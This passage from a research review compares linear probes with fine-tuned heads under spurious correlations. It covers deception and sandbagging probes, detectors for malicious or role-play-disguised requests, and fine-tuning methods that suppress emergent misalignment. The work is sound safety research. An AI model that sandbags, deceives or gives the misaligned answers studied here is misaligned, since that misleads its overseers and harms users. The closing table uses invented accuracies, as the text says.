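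Using only the 19 selected components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the target-guided one on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. This is better evidence for transferable features than the target-guided search because the selection didn't use the target labels. The 19 components also outperformed both the other 81 and the 19 with the highest variance, though a comparison with many random sets of 19 would still be useful. The components' descriptions are not very distinctive. For example, one heavily weighted component supposedly contrasts denial with admission, while one of the transferable ones contrasts denial with giving details.

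### Learning a shared direction from labeled contexts

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, limit the probe in another way, using labels for the context of each training example. Their method, CARE, learns a direction $w_0$ for all contexts and a correction $w_z$ for each context $z$, perpendicular to $w_0$. With both scaled to length 1, the score during training is

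$$w_0\cdot h+w_z\cdot h+b .$$

The correction can absorb what is peculiar to a context, and at test time the shared direction can be used alone.

In one experiment, the property was whether a request was harmful, and the context was whether it was direct or disguised, for example as role-play. In the training data, 95% of harmful requests were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were direct. The test data reversed these proportions. Another experiment did the same with singular and plural subjects in simple and complex sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent on the reversed data.

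| Task and model | Mass-mean probe | Logistic probe | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2, layer 10 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 84.5 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B, layer 10 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 22.7 | 37.2 | 51.5 |

The mass-mean probe on GPT-2 follows the context almost perfectly, even though 5% of its training examples contradict that rule. Its result is nearly as bad as LoRA's on the length shift in GENIES, and training the probe didn't change the model's weights.

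CARE's improvement shows that the frozen activations contained a better direction than the one ordinary fitting found. On a new dataset of harmful requests, the shared direction from Gemma-2B scored 79.7%, compared with 65.7% for logistic regression. Three established methods for finding a direction that works across contexts did little better than logistic regression in the two Gemma tests, even though they received the same context labels as CARE. But on Qwen, CARE scored only at chance when the correlation reversed. CARE also requires developers to know which contexts matter, as does fitting a probe on examples where truth and a rival property disagree.

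### Asking the model to classify the text before reading it

Developers can also change the activations that the probe reads by adding an instruction to the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on probes for malicious requests. They added a short text after the user's message and read the activation at the last token of that text. One version tells the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and another uses the meaningless classes A and B.

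Each of the 13 benchmarks was held out of training in turn and used for testing. Nine contain malicious requests, which the probe had to rank above harmless requests from a shared pool. The table gives the average change in AUROC, multiplied by 100, compared with using no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
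| Instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a malicious-or-benign classification improved the result in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Asking for a classification into A and B helped almost as much, so better ranking doesn't require naming the concept, and the improvement may not come from the model forming a concept of maliciousness that the probe can read more easily. Naming the concept matters more when few false alarms are acceptable. At a false alarm rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised the share of malicious requests caught by Llama's probe by about 20 points, while the A and B version lowered it by about 8.

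David and Fomin suggest that the added text aligns the directions for different kinds of attack. On Gemma, a mass-mean direction computed from all but one source of attacks had an AUROC of 0.74 on the remaining source, and any added text raised this to about 0.93. Such alignment can't explain the gain on Llama, where the same kind of direction already scored 0.93 without added text, yet the classification instruction helped most. The study shows that better readouts are possible on a frozen model, but it gives only weak support for asking the model to think about the relevant concept.

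### Concept ablation fine-tuning

On the fine-tuning side, the best-known method is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe it and compare it with a successor. CAFT works as follows:

1. Find candidate directions in the activations. One version uses principal components and another uses features from a sparse autoencoder.
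2. Interpret the candidates and select those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual, but remove the selected directions from the activations on every forward pass, with the same kind of projection that HARVE applies to the head vector.

Later layers then receive no information along these directions. The gradient passing back through this step also loses its component along them, so it does not train earlier layers to represent the concept there.

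The choice of direction in step 2 is critical. In the version of the earlier truth and length example where every true response is longer than every false one, removing the length axis leaves only truth to separate the classes, so the head learns the right rule. Removing the mass-mean direction, (4, 4), instead makes the two classes identical in the remaining dimension, so the head can't learn to tell them apart.

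The main test concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The task score is the percentage of code completions that are vulnerable, so a higher score means the model learned the fine-tuning task better. The score was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

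| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, direction from labeled answers, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT using principal components removed most of the misalignment and kept about 83% of the task improvement. Some of the reduction could come from the model learning less of the training data, the fine-tuning version of the weak-fit problem. The labeled gradient method illustrates this risk, since its misalignment rate rose from 0.6% to 3.3% when a second epoch (another pass through the data) brought the task score back up.

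### Successors to concept ablation

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP, the last method in the table, to block new reliance on a feature without deleting the feature. They first fine-tune the model normally with LoRA. In each adapted weight matrix, they find the output direction $u$ and input direction $v$ that account for the largest part of the change. They discard this model and fine-tune again from the start, replacing each gradient $g$ with

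$$g-(u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top .$$

GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted concept, but it relies on that concept causing the largest coherent change in the weights. If one useful skill dominates the update, GRASP would suppress that skill instead. On insecure code, it eliminated misaligned answers and kept about 97% of the task improvement, so weaker learning can't explain why the misaligned answers disappeared.

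A test with Reddit posts on personal finance gave less clear results. Fine-tuning on a mostly right-leaning selection of these posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality score for financial advice was higher with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.99 against 0.77), but both scores were well below the original model's 1.69.

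Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing its activations on identical responses after prompts describing a reckless or a careful speaker. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions, as a control, left the rate at 27.5%.

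However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its task adherence fell from 0.902 to zero. The trained behavior is itself a kind of recklessness, so removing the unwanted feature also removed the intended behavior. Removing a reward model's length direction could likewise remove information about quality if the two overlap.

Nadaf also projected his directions out of the weight gradient, which had no effect (26.6% misaligned, compared with 26.7%). GRASP's gradient projection worked, possibly because its directions come from a model already fine-tuned on the same data, whereas Nadaf's came from the model before fine-tuning. The models and datasets differ too, so this is only a guess.

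*BLOCK-EM* penalizes features instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduce it in a misaligned copy. During fine-tuning, a feature that increases with misalignment adds

$$\max\big(0,\;z_{\text{tuned}}-z_{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

to the loss, where $z$ is the feature's activation. Features that decrease with misalignment have the reverse penalty. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% and in-domain performance by about 4%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features didn't work.

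The misalignment gradually returned with more epochs, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all layers after the one with the penalty. They found new features at that layer that could produce it. Fine-tuning can therefore produce the same behavior through other features, so blocking a cue's known direction at the start doesn't guarantee that the finished model ignores the cue.

These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning generalizes badly because it strengthens particular features. But they measure what a model writes, not how well a fine-tuned head judges responses. *FiLoRA* (2026) is closer to that problem. It reports that a form of LoRA trained to focus on some features and ignore others made more stable predictions than ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning when misleading features were removed.

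### A crossed experiment

Probes and fine-tuned models both generalized better when researchers steered them away from misleading features. The improvement in probes means that the frozen model often holds more transferable information than ordinary fitting extracts, which supports one half of the shared-direction explanation. But it also means that ordinary probes pick up misleading features, which weakens the claim that probes transfer because they find the general direction. None of these studies measures whether the gap between a probe and a fine-tuned head narrows once the misleading features are gone.

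Existing work covers parts of the comparison. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that probes on a frozen model relied more on texture as it became a more reliable cue, and their accuracy on images where texture and object conflicted fell from 57% to 11%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that a profession probe on a small language model relied mostly on gender when it was trained on data such as male professors and female nurses. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the matching case with the cue removed, where gender features are set to zero before a linear classifier predicts profession from a frozen model's features.

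The following design, which is a suggestion and not a published experiment, would put all the cases together:

1. Choose one base model, one layer and token position for the readout, and one labeling rule. Prepare two source datasets of equal size. In one, the cue always agrees with the label, and in the other it is equally common in both classes.
2. On each dataset, fit a linear readout with the body frozen, and train the same kind of readout together with the layers below it. Use the same tuning effort, choose settings only on source data, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
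3. Score many random directions on the same activations, choosing the sign of each by its accuracy on the source data.
4. Test everything on the same set of shifts and publish the result for each shift, since one or two shifts can produce most of an average lead.

The effect of the cue on the gap is

$$\big(A_{\text{frozen}}-A_{\text{tuned}}\big)_{\text{cue present}}-\big(A_{\text{frozen}}-A_{\text{tuned}}\big)_{\text{cue removed}},$$

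where $A$ is accuracy on the target data. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for a shift that reverses the cue.

| Explanation acting alone | Frozen, cue present | Tuned, cue present | Frozen, cue removed | Tuned, cue removed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 75 | 45 | 77 | 80 | 33 |
| Feature distortion | 75 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 0 |
| Weak fit | 40 | 10 | 77 | 80 | 33 |

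The shared-direction and weak-fit explanations both predict that the gap will close, so that result alone can't distinguish them. They predict different accuracies for the frozen probe when the cue is present. A probe that scores 75% must be using something that still predicts the label after the reversal, but one that scores 40% may be no better than the random directions.

Balancing the data is a better way to remove the cue than deleting a direction, because the deleted direction may contain part of the concept. Deletion could be an additional condition. With either method, the researchers should test the trained judges on pairs of responses that differ only in the cue, since *BLOCK-EM* shows that a model can recover a blocked behavior through other features.
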